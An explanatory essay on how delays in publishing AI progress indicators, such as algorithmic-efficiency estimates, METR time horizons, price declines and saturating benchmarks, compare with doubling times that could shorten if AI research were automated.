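# How fast AI progress is measured and reported, compared with how fast it could accelerate

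## How a measurement delay compares with a doubling time

Researchers who track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) measure how capable AI systems are, what they cost to build and run, and how quickly both change. Most people outside AI companies follow that progress through indicators, which are repeated measurements such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), estimates of the computing power needed for a given level of performance, model release dates, and figures that companies publish about their own work. Research groups such as Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, compile many of these indicators.

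Every indicator is published at intervals and describes a time already past. This does little harm with unemployment figures, because employment seldom changes much in a quarter. But some measures of AI double in less than a year, and they could double even faster if AI systems take over the research and development (R&D) that produces better AI systems, which is called AI R&D automation. When growth is fast enough, a delay that would otherwise hardly matter can hide nearly all of it. It therefore makes sense to compare a delay with the doubling time, which is how long the measured quantity takes to double.

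### The age of a reading

Suppose a research group collects data until the end of June and publishes the result at the end of December. On the day of publication the newest data are already six months old; those six months are the publication lag. If the group publishes once a year, someone who looks up the figure the following December, just before the next edition, relies on data eighteen months old. So the age of the information, meaning how old the newest published data are when someone consults them, is at worst

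A = update interval + publication lag

This way of counting comes from a theory that engineers developed for networks in which sensors or vehicles send time-stamped reports to a monitor (surveyed in *Age of Information*, Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020). The age of the latest report received rises by one day per day and drops when a new report arrives, so its graph is a sawtooth. It never drops to zero, because each report ages on the way. When the interval between reports and the lag before they arrive are both constant, the average age is half the interval plus the lag, or twelve months in the example.

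Irregular publication raises the average age of the information, because the general formula squares the interval between updates and so gives long gaps more weight than short ones. Updates that arrive every six months add three months to the average age. Updates that alternate between one-month and eleven-month gaps also arrive every six months on average, but they add about five months. A network that sends reports as fast as it can may also deliver old ones, because they queue behind each other, and Yates and colleagues note that sending fewer can make the information fresher. A small evaluation team that insists on testing every new model in order of release can have the same problem.

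The formula leaves out the delay added by the observation window, the period a reading averages over. A twelve-month average roughly reflects conditions in the middle of that period, half a year before the last data point. If the yearly indicator above were such an average, its figure would in effect be up to two years old.

### How much growth an old reading leaves out

A quantity with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in a time t. If the latest reading has age A, the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^(A/T) since then, which the reading doesn't show.

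For the yearly indicator with a six-month lag, A is 18 months. With a doubling time of eight months, that is 2.25 doublings, so the true value is about 4.8 times the published one. Halving the doubling time to four months squares this factor, to about 23.

| Doubling time | Growth missed on publication day (data 6 months old) | At the average age (12 months) | Just before the next update (18 months) |
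|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 23-fold |
| 2 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 4,096-fold | about 262,000-fold |

Even the middle column understates the average missed growth. The missed growth is much larger in the last months before an update than in the first, so at a two-month doubling time it averages about 121-fold over the whole year, not 64-fold. Yates and colleagues describe a similar contrast in the estimation of physical systems, where the error from old data levels off as the data age if the system is stable but grows exponentially if it is unstable.

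Old data can still give a good estimate if the trend has stayed steady. If a quantity has doubled every eight months for ten years, multiplying an eighteen-month-old figure by 4.8 will probably give a value close to the current one. This method fails when the trend changes, and the old data would not show the change. If the doubling time had fallen to four months just after the last measurement, the extrapolated figure would be too low by a factor of 4.8. If it had fallen to one month, the figure would be too low by a factor of about 55,000.

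### Seeing that the pace has changed

One measurement is enough to estimate the level of AI capability, but detecting a change in the pace of progress takes several, because the pace is the slope of a line through the measurements and each has some error.

The arithmetic is easiest with logarithms. Take the base-2 logarithm of every reading, and steady growth becomes a straight line that climbs 1/T doublings a month. Suppose there are n readings, d months apart, and random error scatters them around the line with a standard deviation of s doublings. The standard error of the fitted slope, the usual measure of how far chance alone may throw it off, is

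s / (d · √(n(n² − 1)/12))

The expression d² · n(n² − 1)/12 is the sum of the squared distances between the reading dates and their midpoint. It grows with roughly the cube of n, so doubling the number of readings at the same spacing cuts the standard error of the slope by a factor of nearly three.

If the doubling time shortens from seven months to four, the slope rises from 0.143 to 0.25 doublings a month, a difference of 0.107. With a reading every two months and an error of half a doubling in each, the standard error of the slope is 0.060 after six readings and 0.047 after seven. The difference first exceeds two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, at the seventh reading. Seven readings span a year, during which the quantity doubles three times.

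A year is also an optimistic figure. The seventh reading has its own publication lag, and because the true difference is then only 2.3 standard errors, chance will keep the measured difference below the threshold in about four cases out of ten. Nine readings, which take sixteen months, reduce that to about one in ten.

Taking readings monthly shortens the delay by only two months, and the analyst then needs eleven of them. Halving the error in each reading shortens it by four months. A larger change can be detected sooner. If the doubling time drops from seven months to two, three readings over four months are enough, and if it drops to one month, two readings are enough. But in both cases, two doublings pass before the change can be detected. The delay measured in doublings, which is what matters to anyone trying to keep up, therefore shrinks much less than the delay in months.

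An error of half a doubling is realistic for one important indicator, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026) estimated the horizon at 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 214 minutes (interval 117 to 480) for OpenAI's GPT-5. Each interval is about two doublings wide. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is close to half a doubling.

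Some of the calculation's assumptions make the change easier to detect than it would be in practice, and others make it harder. The calculation treats the old rate as exactly known, although METR's estimate of the long-run doubling time ranges from 162 to 223 days. Allowing for this uncertainty only lowers the 2.3 standard errors to about 2.2. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows when the change happened and which readings to fit the new line to, but in practice nobody knows either at the time.

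The assumption of independent errors can also make the formula overstate the uncertainty in a slope. METR tests its models on largely the same tasks, so a mistake about how long those tasks take people raises or lowers all the horizons together and barely changes the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a fuller account of the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

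Assuming a constant error of half a doubling is too optimistic when errors grow with the difficulty of the tasks, because such errors change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which no one can test with the public data. Changing the task set can also change the slope. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for a largely overlapping set of models. Someone comparing the two figures could have mistaken the change in tasks for an acceleration. The error is also unlikely to stay at half a doubling, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

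### Where eight, four, two and one months come from

Two of the doubling times in the table are based on observed trends. Eight months is Epoch AI's estimate of the time it takes to halve the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance. Four months is roughly METR's estimate of the doubling time for the time horizon since 2023. The 89-day figure for the period since 2024 is already between two and four months.

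The two-month and one-month doubling times are hypothetical. They come from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In it, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what happens once AI systems can do all the research work at an AI company. They estimate that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months and guess that full automation would shorten this to "a month or two", which they call a ballpark figure. Relative to the eight-month trend, the four doubling times correspond to acceleration factors of one, two, four and eight.

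These doubling times do not all measure the same thing. Eth and Davidson report an eight-month doubling for training efficiency and, over a partly overlapping period, a 3.6-month doubling for the amount of text a model of given quality handles per dollar. The second figure also includes cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses "effective training compute", which combines more hardware with better software and was doubling about every three months. A model whose time horizon has doubled is not necessarily twice as cheap to use, and no fixed rate converts one kind of doubling into the other.

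Some indicators have no doubling time. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI combines statistically from many benchmarks. The zero on its scale is set by convention, so a "twofold" rise isn't meaningful. The progress that an old ECI reading leaves out is its age in months times the number of points gained per month. This seems much milder than 2^(A/T), possibly because of the scale. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen in a roughly straight line. Because Elo is logarithmic, the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

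Ord compares the time horizon to a machine's mean time between failures, which goes to infinity when the machine stops making mistakes on its job. A time horizon could therefore double ever faster, without limit, while the model only approached perfect reliability on one kind of task.

### How short could a doubling time get?

Eth and Davidson's case for very short doubling times starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In 2025 they estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, rising to many millions within a few years. If each copy could do a researcher's job, the research workforce would suddenly become far larger.

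What happens next depends on what Eth and Davidson call r, the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Together, these effects make each doubling take 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and progress fizzles out after a roughly thirtyfold gain in a bit under a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The evidence does not settle whether r is above or below 1. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 0.5 and 2.

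The most serious doubt concerns that fixed stock of chips, because part of past software progress may have come from algorithms that only work well at larger scale, and so from growth in computing power. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of good training data would lengthen each step by a similar proportion, so each step would still be shorter than the last. But it also concedes that if progress would run at half speed with training compute held constant, r would halve, and that this could very plausibly block an explosion. Halving the image-recognition estimate gives an r of 0.7, the case in which progress fizzles out.

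A feedback loop also takes time to complete. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, training a leading model takes about three months, getting new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Davidson examines the training lag in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025). A company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of improving models. Under his central assumptions, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, and retraining adds one more doubling to halve the length of the run. So retraining slows the acceleration without stopping it. The slowdown is much greater if full automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take 100 days. His simple model then takes more than ten months to reach its runaway point unless he uses extreme values.

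A three-month training run does not rule out a one-month doubling time. Ord separates the generation time, which is how long the loop takes to go round once, from the doubling time, which is the generation time divided by the number of doublings per round. A three-month loop that improves the system eightfold per round has a doubling time of one month, and one that improves it 2.8-fold has a doubling time of two months. A minimum generation time would, however, rule out growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. If every round delivers the same proportional gain, growth settles into a steady exponential, possibly a very steep one, once the loop can get no shorter. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. He also proposes that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, which no indicator currently covers.

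Progress through a loop of this kind comes in steps, so a doubling time of one month could look to an outside observer like three months without progress followed by an eightfold jump. Whether growth explodes depends on the whole future course of the feedback, which even good data from a few months cannot determine. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

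Others doubt that the fast trends describe research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that people extrapolate from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This weakens the case for short doubling times, because the feedback loop runs on real research rather than benchmark tasks. The loop may still be strong, but the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when it starts. A fair reading is that a doubling time of four months is established for one measure, two months and one month are possible but have not been observed, and anything much shorter rests on models alone. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the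 theoretical limit at about one doubling a day.

### When an indicator comes early enough to warn

An indicator is useful as a warning only if people learn from it in time to do something. Let the lead be the time between the moment when the measured quantity first shows the sign and the event that people want to prepare for. The condition is

lead > A + time needed to act

If the sign is a change of pace rather than a level, the months needed to collect enough readings add to the delay. The time needed to act varies, since a company can halt a training run in a day once it decides to, while a legislature may need years to pass a law. It is therefore best to leave that time unspecified and compare it with whatever time remains.

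Davidson's model of retraining gives estimates of the time between full AI R&D automation and the model's runaway point. With a middling assumption about how fast progress accelerates, that time is 16 months if training runs initially take 100 days, 10 months if they initially take 30 days, and 5 months if no retraining is needed. The yearly indicator with a six-month lag can be 18 months out of date, so it may come too late in all three cases, even for someone who could act instantly. A quarterly indicator with a one-month lag is at most four months out of date, which leaves at least 12 months, 6 months or 1 month to act.

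How far ahead an indicator changes depends on what it measures, while the age of its data depends on how often and how promptly someone publishes it. An indicator published rarely can therefore give more warning than one published often. A yearly survey of something that changes two years before full automation gives at least six months' warning, even when its data is oldest. A weekly figure that changes only a month before full automation gives about three weeks.

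## Yearly and rarer estimates of algorithmic progress

If AI systems took over AI research, better algorithms would be among the first results, because a company can adopt them without building new chips or factories. Researchers call these gains algorithmic progress and measure them by how much less computing power (compute) a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The halving time for compute therefore equals the doubling time for efficiency. Estimates of training efficiency have tended to appear one to three years apart, and they differ from one another by more than the acceleration a reader would want to detect.

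### Separating better algorithms from bigger training runs

Companies usually improve their algorithms while enlarging their training runs, so an analyst has to work out how much each contributed to the gains. One way is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and plot their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The slope of a line fitted to the points gives the rate of algorithmic progress.

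The best-known study instead fits one formula to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, an empirical formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of a text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants that the analyst fits to the data. One of them, E, is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became.

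To bring in time, Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as a larger model and more text. They replace N with N·e^(gt) and D with D·e^(ht), where t is the time since a reference date and the fit supplies the growth rates g and h. A model from 2023 then performs like a larger model from 2018 that had learned from more text. Effective size doubles in T_N = ln 2/g and effective data in T_D = ln 2/h. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, the growth rates add, and the doubling time T for effective compute follows from

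1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight.

Ho and colleagues collected published test results from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves, all on standard collections of text such as passages from Wikipedia. They found more than 400 models, but only 231, dating from 2012 to 2023, had enough information to use. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted results for models not used to fit it. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. The ten best versions together give 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6.

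### The age of the 2024 estimate

Earlier estimates of this kind covered image recognition. In May 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI reported that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means the compute needed halved about every 16 months. In December 2022, 31 months later, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI used a statistical model of image classifiers up to that year to estimate a halving time of nine months. The language-model study came out 15 months after that, in March 2024.

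The study's data end in 2023, so they are about three years old in December 2026. If the halving time has stayed at eight months, the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved 4.5 times since then. Matching the newest models in the study should now take about 1/23 of the compute they needed.

Even when it was published, the study could not have shown a recent change of pace, because it covers twelve years. If equal numbers of models had appeared in each year and the pace had doubled at the start of the last one, a straight line fitted to all twelve years would be only 2% steeper, and the halving time would drop from 8.4 months to 8.2. If the pace had doubled two years before the end, the fitted halving time would still be 7.8 months. Ho and colleagues had relatively few models from before 2017, so recent years count for somewhat more than in this simple case, but the change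 would still be too small to detect with an uncertainty interval ten months wide.

They tested for a speed-up by estimating separate halving times before and after a cutoff year, for every cutoff from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was always faster in the later period, but the difference was pronounced only for the 2017 cutoff. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and warned that their test was too weak to exclude a smaller one.

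The interval has since widened. Anson Ho's retrospective for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a recalculated range for the 2024 study of 1.5× to 64× a year, with the central estimate unchanged at 3×. This range corresponds to halving times from about 20 months down to two. If algorithmic progress had become four times as fast, the halving time would be 2.1 months, still inside the interval.

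### Newer estimates

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of running a model rather than training one. It first appeared in November 2025 and used prices from April 2024 to that month. For each model, the researchers multiplied the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it processed in a benchmark by the lowest available price, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. Among models that no earlier one had beaten on both cost and score, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate algorithmic progress, they looked only at open-weight models, whose prices contain little profit margin because anyone can download and run them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall in cost was a factor of about 3 a year.

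A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. Catch-up progress here means how fast later developers can cut the compute needed to reach an existing capability. The analysis combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an average of benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and draws a separate trend line for each score level. A weighted average of the slopes gives 60× a year, and the median gives 16×. The author forecast about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

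The newest estimate again concerns prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

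Dividing 12 by the base-2 logarithm of a yearly factor turns it into a halving time in months.

| Estimate | What fell | Newest data | Published | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to train a model to a fixed accuracy in predicting text | 2023 | March 2024 | 3× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model at a fixed score, less hardware and competition effects | November 2025 | November 2025 | 3× | 7.6 months |
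| MIRI | Compute to train a model to a fixed score | September 2025 | December 2025 | 16× to 60× | 3 to 2 months |
| Roodman and Bye | Cost of running a model at a fixed score | mid-2026 | September 2026 | 13× | 3.2 months |

Replacing the 2024 figure with MIRI's higher one would make the halving time appear to drop from eight months to two. Eth and Davidson, in the Forethought paper discussed above, guess that full automation of AI research would produce about the same acceleration. But the 2024 and MIRI figures come from different methods applied to different kinds of performance.

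Distinguishing a change of pace from a change of method requires applying one method to several periods. Roodman and Bye come closest to this for prices, and they report, from coarser evidence, that the rate was roughly the same 13× as far back as November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. If that is right, prices were already falling this fast while the 2024 study was still collecting models, and most of the gap between 3× and 13× comes from a difference in what researchers measured.

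*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three similar estimates: the eight months for training, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about 4× a year (six months), and the 7.6 months from benchmark prices. It argues that they describe different things, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. It attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. As the large models improve, so do the small ones trained on them, and each year a cheaper model reaches the previous year's score.

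### Sources of bias

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stage when companies teach the model to follow instructions and reason step by step. Much recent progress has come from post-training. According to a table of estimates that Epoch AI published with Ho's article, early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on some benchmarks. Leaving out post-training makes the 3× figure too low as a measure of all software progress.

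It may also be too high as a measure of better ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study implies for the decade up to 2023. They removed important innovations from a model one at a time and measured the loss in efficiency. These innovations explained less than a factor of 10 at small scale, and a survey of other published innovations added less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gap came from algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In one comparison, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network in a small run, but 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

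This supports the earlier worry that software progress would slow if the stock of chips stayed fixed. However, the experiments use at most 10^18 arithmetic operations, and the conclusions extend to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic, though he still thinks that scale and better data both account for much of the measured progress.

MIRI's method has a different weakness, in that few models define each line. At one score level, the fitted rate is about 30,000× a year. Including xAI's Grok 4 gives an even higher rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and, by outside estimates, about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a factor of 244 million a year. Ho doubts that this reflects real progress.

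Critics of the analysis suspected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, caused the high result, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for less efficient algorithms. Removing both models lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×, so they do not explain the high result. Two other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may owe part of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks. Reasoning models also do more of their computing when they answer, so their training compute no longer includes all the compute needed to reach a score. Both effects make catch-up look faster than it is. The critics still considered 3× too low for catch-up, and one of them forecast a fall of about 13× over the following year, which is well within MIRI's range.

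Statistical models also tend to assume that all companies have equally good software at any given date, although some are plainly ahead. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could make one of Ho's estimates of the growth rate up to nine times too high. After weighing these problems, Ho puts software progress at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That interval corresponds to halving times from a year down to about two months, a range that includes both the slow and the fast figures in the table.

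Prices are easier to observe than training compute, but they reflect more than algorithmic progress. A company can charge a premium for a capability that nobody else sells, and investors may let it sell at a loss. The rate of decline also depends on how recently a score was first reached. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year two years later. A study with many recently reached scores will therefore find faster progress than a study with older ones, even if the underlying pace is the same. The results in *The Price of Progress* fit this pattern, since the cost of the highest band of scores on the science test fell 31× a year and that of the lowest only 1.7×.

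Other price estimates vary widely. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* bases its figure on two coding benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a decline of "very roughly" 5× to 10× a year. In its main example, the cost of reaching a given score on a mathematics benchmark fell threefold in eight months, or about 5× a year.

The widest spread of estimates comes from a single dataset, the 21,024 price observations for 3,208 models in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026). When Zhu followed the price of each model over time, as statistical agencies do for software, prices over 2025 and 2026 fell by about 10% a year. After an adjustment for the quality of the models on sale, they fell by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper.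 Dropping the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the quality-adjusted rate of 0.73 log points a year by 0.49. A small change in which benchmarks count can therefore look like a large change of pace.

### Why new estimates take so long

Estimating training efficiency requires each model's release date, performance on a common test, and training compute. Leading companies often do not disclose their compute, so analysts must estimate it from outside or leave the model out. MIRI's analysis omitted o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, for lack of a good compute estimate. That model might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would have made the line for that level less steep. Public figures on post-training compute are even scarcer, and Ho thinks they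 are too sparse to support any reliable growth trend.

Shared tests also stop being useful over time. The 2024 study could cover twelve years because researchers had used the same text collections throughout, but performance on these measures little of the skills that companies now try to improve. Modern benchmarks reflect those skills better but saturate within a few years, so analysts have to join short series together.

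Catch-up estimates have a further delay that funding can't remove. Nobody can calculate how fast the compute needed for a new level of capability is falling until someone reaches that level again with less compute. The method therefore can't measure this progress for the newest models, where a reader would most want to detect an acceleration.

Researchers can avoid this problem by training old and new designs side by side, but convincing experiments would need far larger runs than academic groups can usually afford. Ho reports that the experiments with removed innovations stayed so small because of a shortage of compute.

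Epoch AI could in principle turn its estimates into a running series, but it has not done so for training efficiency. Its page *AI software progress* collects separate reports, newsletters and short analyses, and the latest general assessment of training efficiency among them is Ho's article from February 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists nothing newer on that question up to December 3, 2026, although Epoch AI does keep its capability index, the ECI, current. The outlook is better for prices, because Roodman and Bye put their data and code online and Zhu used only free public sources, so other researchers could repeat either calculation.

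### Calibration rather than warning

MIRI's newest data come from September 2025 and are fourteen months old in December 2026, less than half the age of the data in the 2024 study that its estimate was meant to correct. But if MIRI is right that the halving time is two to three months, there have been five to seven halvings since its data end, compared with 4.5 since the 2024 study's data end, at that study's slower rate.

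Algorithmic progress also gives little advance notice that AI research is speeding up, because it is an output of that research and speeds up only afterward. If partial automation had already raised the pace, an estimate could still give some warning before full automation, but only if it were published quickly and had an uncertainty interval narrow enough to show the difference. None of the training estimates meets either condition.

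Yearly and rarer estimates are more useful for calibrating models of what automation would do. The measured rate of progress is an input to r, Forethought's measure of the returns to research effort. Past software progress of 3× a year means 1.6 doublings a year, and 10× means 3.3, so replacing 3× with 10× while keeping the same estimate of research effort roughly doubles r and makes an explosion look more likely. Ho makes the same correction, but then lowers r to account for the contribution of growth in training compute. After reviewing the evidence, he finds a software explosion less likely than he did before, though he still gives roughly a 15% chance to software progress of five orders of magnitude in a year. For this kind of argument, separating ideas from compute matters more than using a recent estimate.

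The cost of reaching a fixed score could become a faster indicator. If someone repeated Roodman and Bye's calculation every quarter with the same two-month lag, the data would never be more than five months old. At 13× a year, the cost would have fallen at most about threefold since the latest data. Using the same method each time would also avoid the jumps that come from comparing different studies. But prices change only once a company sells the improved model, and a rush of competitors or a change in profit margins could look the same as better algorithms. The series could show outsiders within a few quarters that software on the market was getting cheaper faster, but they would need other evidence to learn why.

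Training efficiency has no such prospect yet. The first three studies came 15 to 31 months apart. If the next one follows MIRI's after a similar gap, it will appear between March 2027 and July 2028.

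## Benchmarks that fill up and the indices built from them

Benchmark scores appear far more often than estimates of algorithmic progress, because developers usually publish them with each new model and outside testers often add their own soon afterward. But a single benchmark saturates after a year or two, when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

### From publication to saturation

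A benchmark usually starts out too hard for every model, and scores climb as developers release better ones. When the best models get nearly everything right, researchers write a harder test. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, had reached that point when nearly 1,000 researchers wrote the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Texas A&M (2026), where one of those researchers works, reported in February that AI systems consistently failed the new exam. But Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3, a model from November 2025, scored 48.4% on it.

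CORE-Bench filled up in fifteen months. It tests whether an AI system, given the code and data behind a published scientific paper, can get the code running and answer questions about the results. When researchers at Princeton University built it in 2024, the best system succeeded about 20% of the time. On December 3, 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reported a score of 95%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, took two years to go from the low single digits to saturation.

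More than half of the rise in scores on CORE-Bench happened in under two weeks, with a single model. In late November 2025, the Princeton group tested Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.5 with its standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use a computer and keep working on a task. The model scored 42%, below the older Opus 4.1's 51%, so a reader of the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard that week could have concluded that progress had stalled. Then Nicholas Carlini ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and the score rose to 78%. Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold, so the newer model had apparently gained an ability that the standard scaffold failed to bring out.

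The rest of the rise, from 78% to 95%, came from correcting the grading. On some tasks, tiny rounding differences had counted as errors. Others could validly be read in more than one way, and one was impossible because a dataset was no longer online. Nobody had noticed these faults while the best systems could not do most of the tasks. Kapoor estimates that automatic grading works for about the first 80% of the benchmark and that the last 20% needs checking by hand. Scores near the top of a test are therefore the least reliable, and correcting them takes extra time.

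FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took somewhat longer to fill up. When Epoch AI published it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. The writer Benjamin Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September of that year, Todd reported a month later in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

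### An exam made from recent failures

Researchers can try to keep a new test from filling up at once by building it from mistakes that current models make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In May and June 2026, the researchers ran each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept only the questions that got at least one wrong answer. When Google published the exam on November 24, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

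A lenient filter partly explains these high scores. One wrong answer in twenty attempts was enough to keep a question, and it could come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Newer models had also come out since June, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names as the most reliable of all.

The exam can still separate these models because Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer every variant correctly on every repeated try. By this standard the top five models average 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. On single tries the same models were only two percentage points apart, or about eleven questions. Weaker models are much less consistent. Across all 18 models,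 the gap between what a model can do with several tries and what it does every time ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Counting only consistent success makes an old test harder without new questions, so the test stays useful for longer. This helps little with the strongest models, since the best one already passes 92.4% of the families. Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, so further gains on this exam will mostly reflect that one skill.

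### Why a saturated test cannot show an acceleration

As models improve, their scores on a test typically follow an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes it with a formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D the difficulty of the test, both in points on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the slope α determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives two tests the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so models must gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data, has a slope of 0.08, and the same increase takes about 35 points.

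Since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the best models have gained about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Suppose this pace doubled. If the top score were 50% on a test whose scores rise as steeply as ARC-AGI's, six months later it would be 81% at the old pace and 95% at the new one, a difference that is easy to notice. If the top score were already 96%, it would instead reach 99.0% or 99.8%. On a test with 45 tasks, as CORE-Bench had, that difference is a third of one task.

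Several tests filling up in quick succession doesn't prove that progress is accelerating either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that nobody knows in advance how steeply scores on each test rise with capability, or how much harder one test is than another. Three tests of similar difficulty with steeply rising scores would fill up at almost the same time even if progress were steady.

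The same curve helps explain why forecasts of single scores can miss by so much. If FrontierMath were as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 32% to 94% would take 17 points, or about fourteen months at the recent pace. Todd's forecast for December could therefore have been wrong by 62 percentage points while being only about fourteen months behind.

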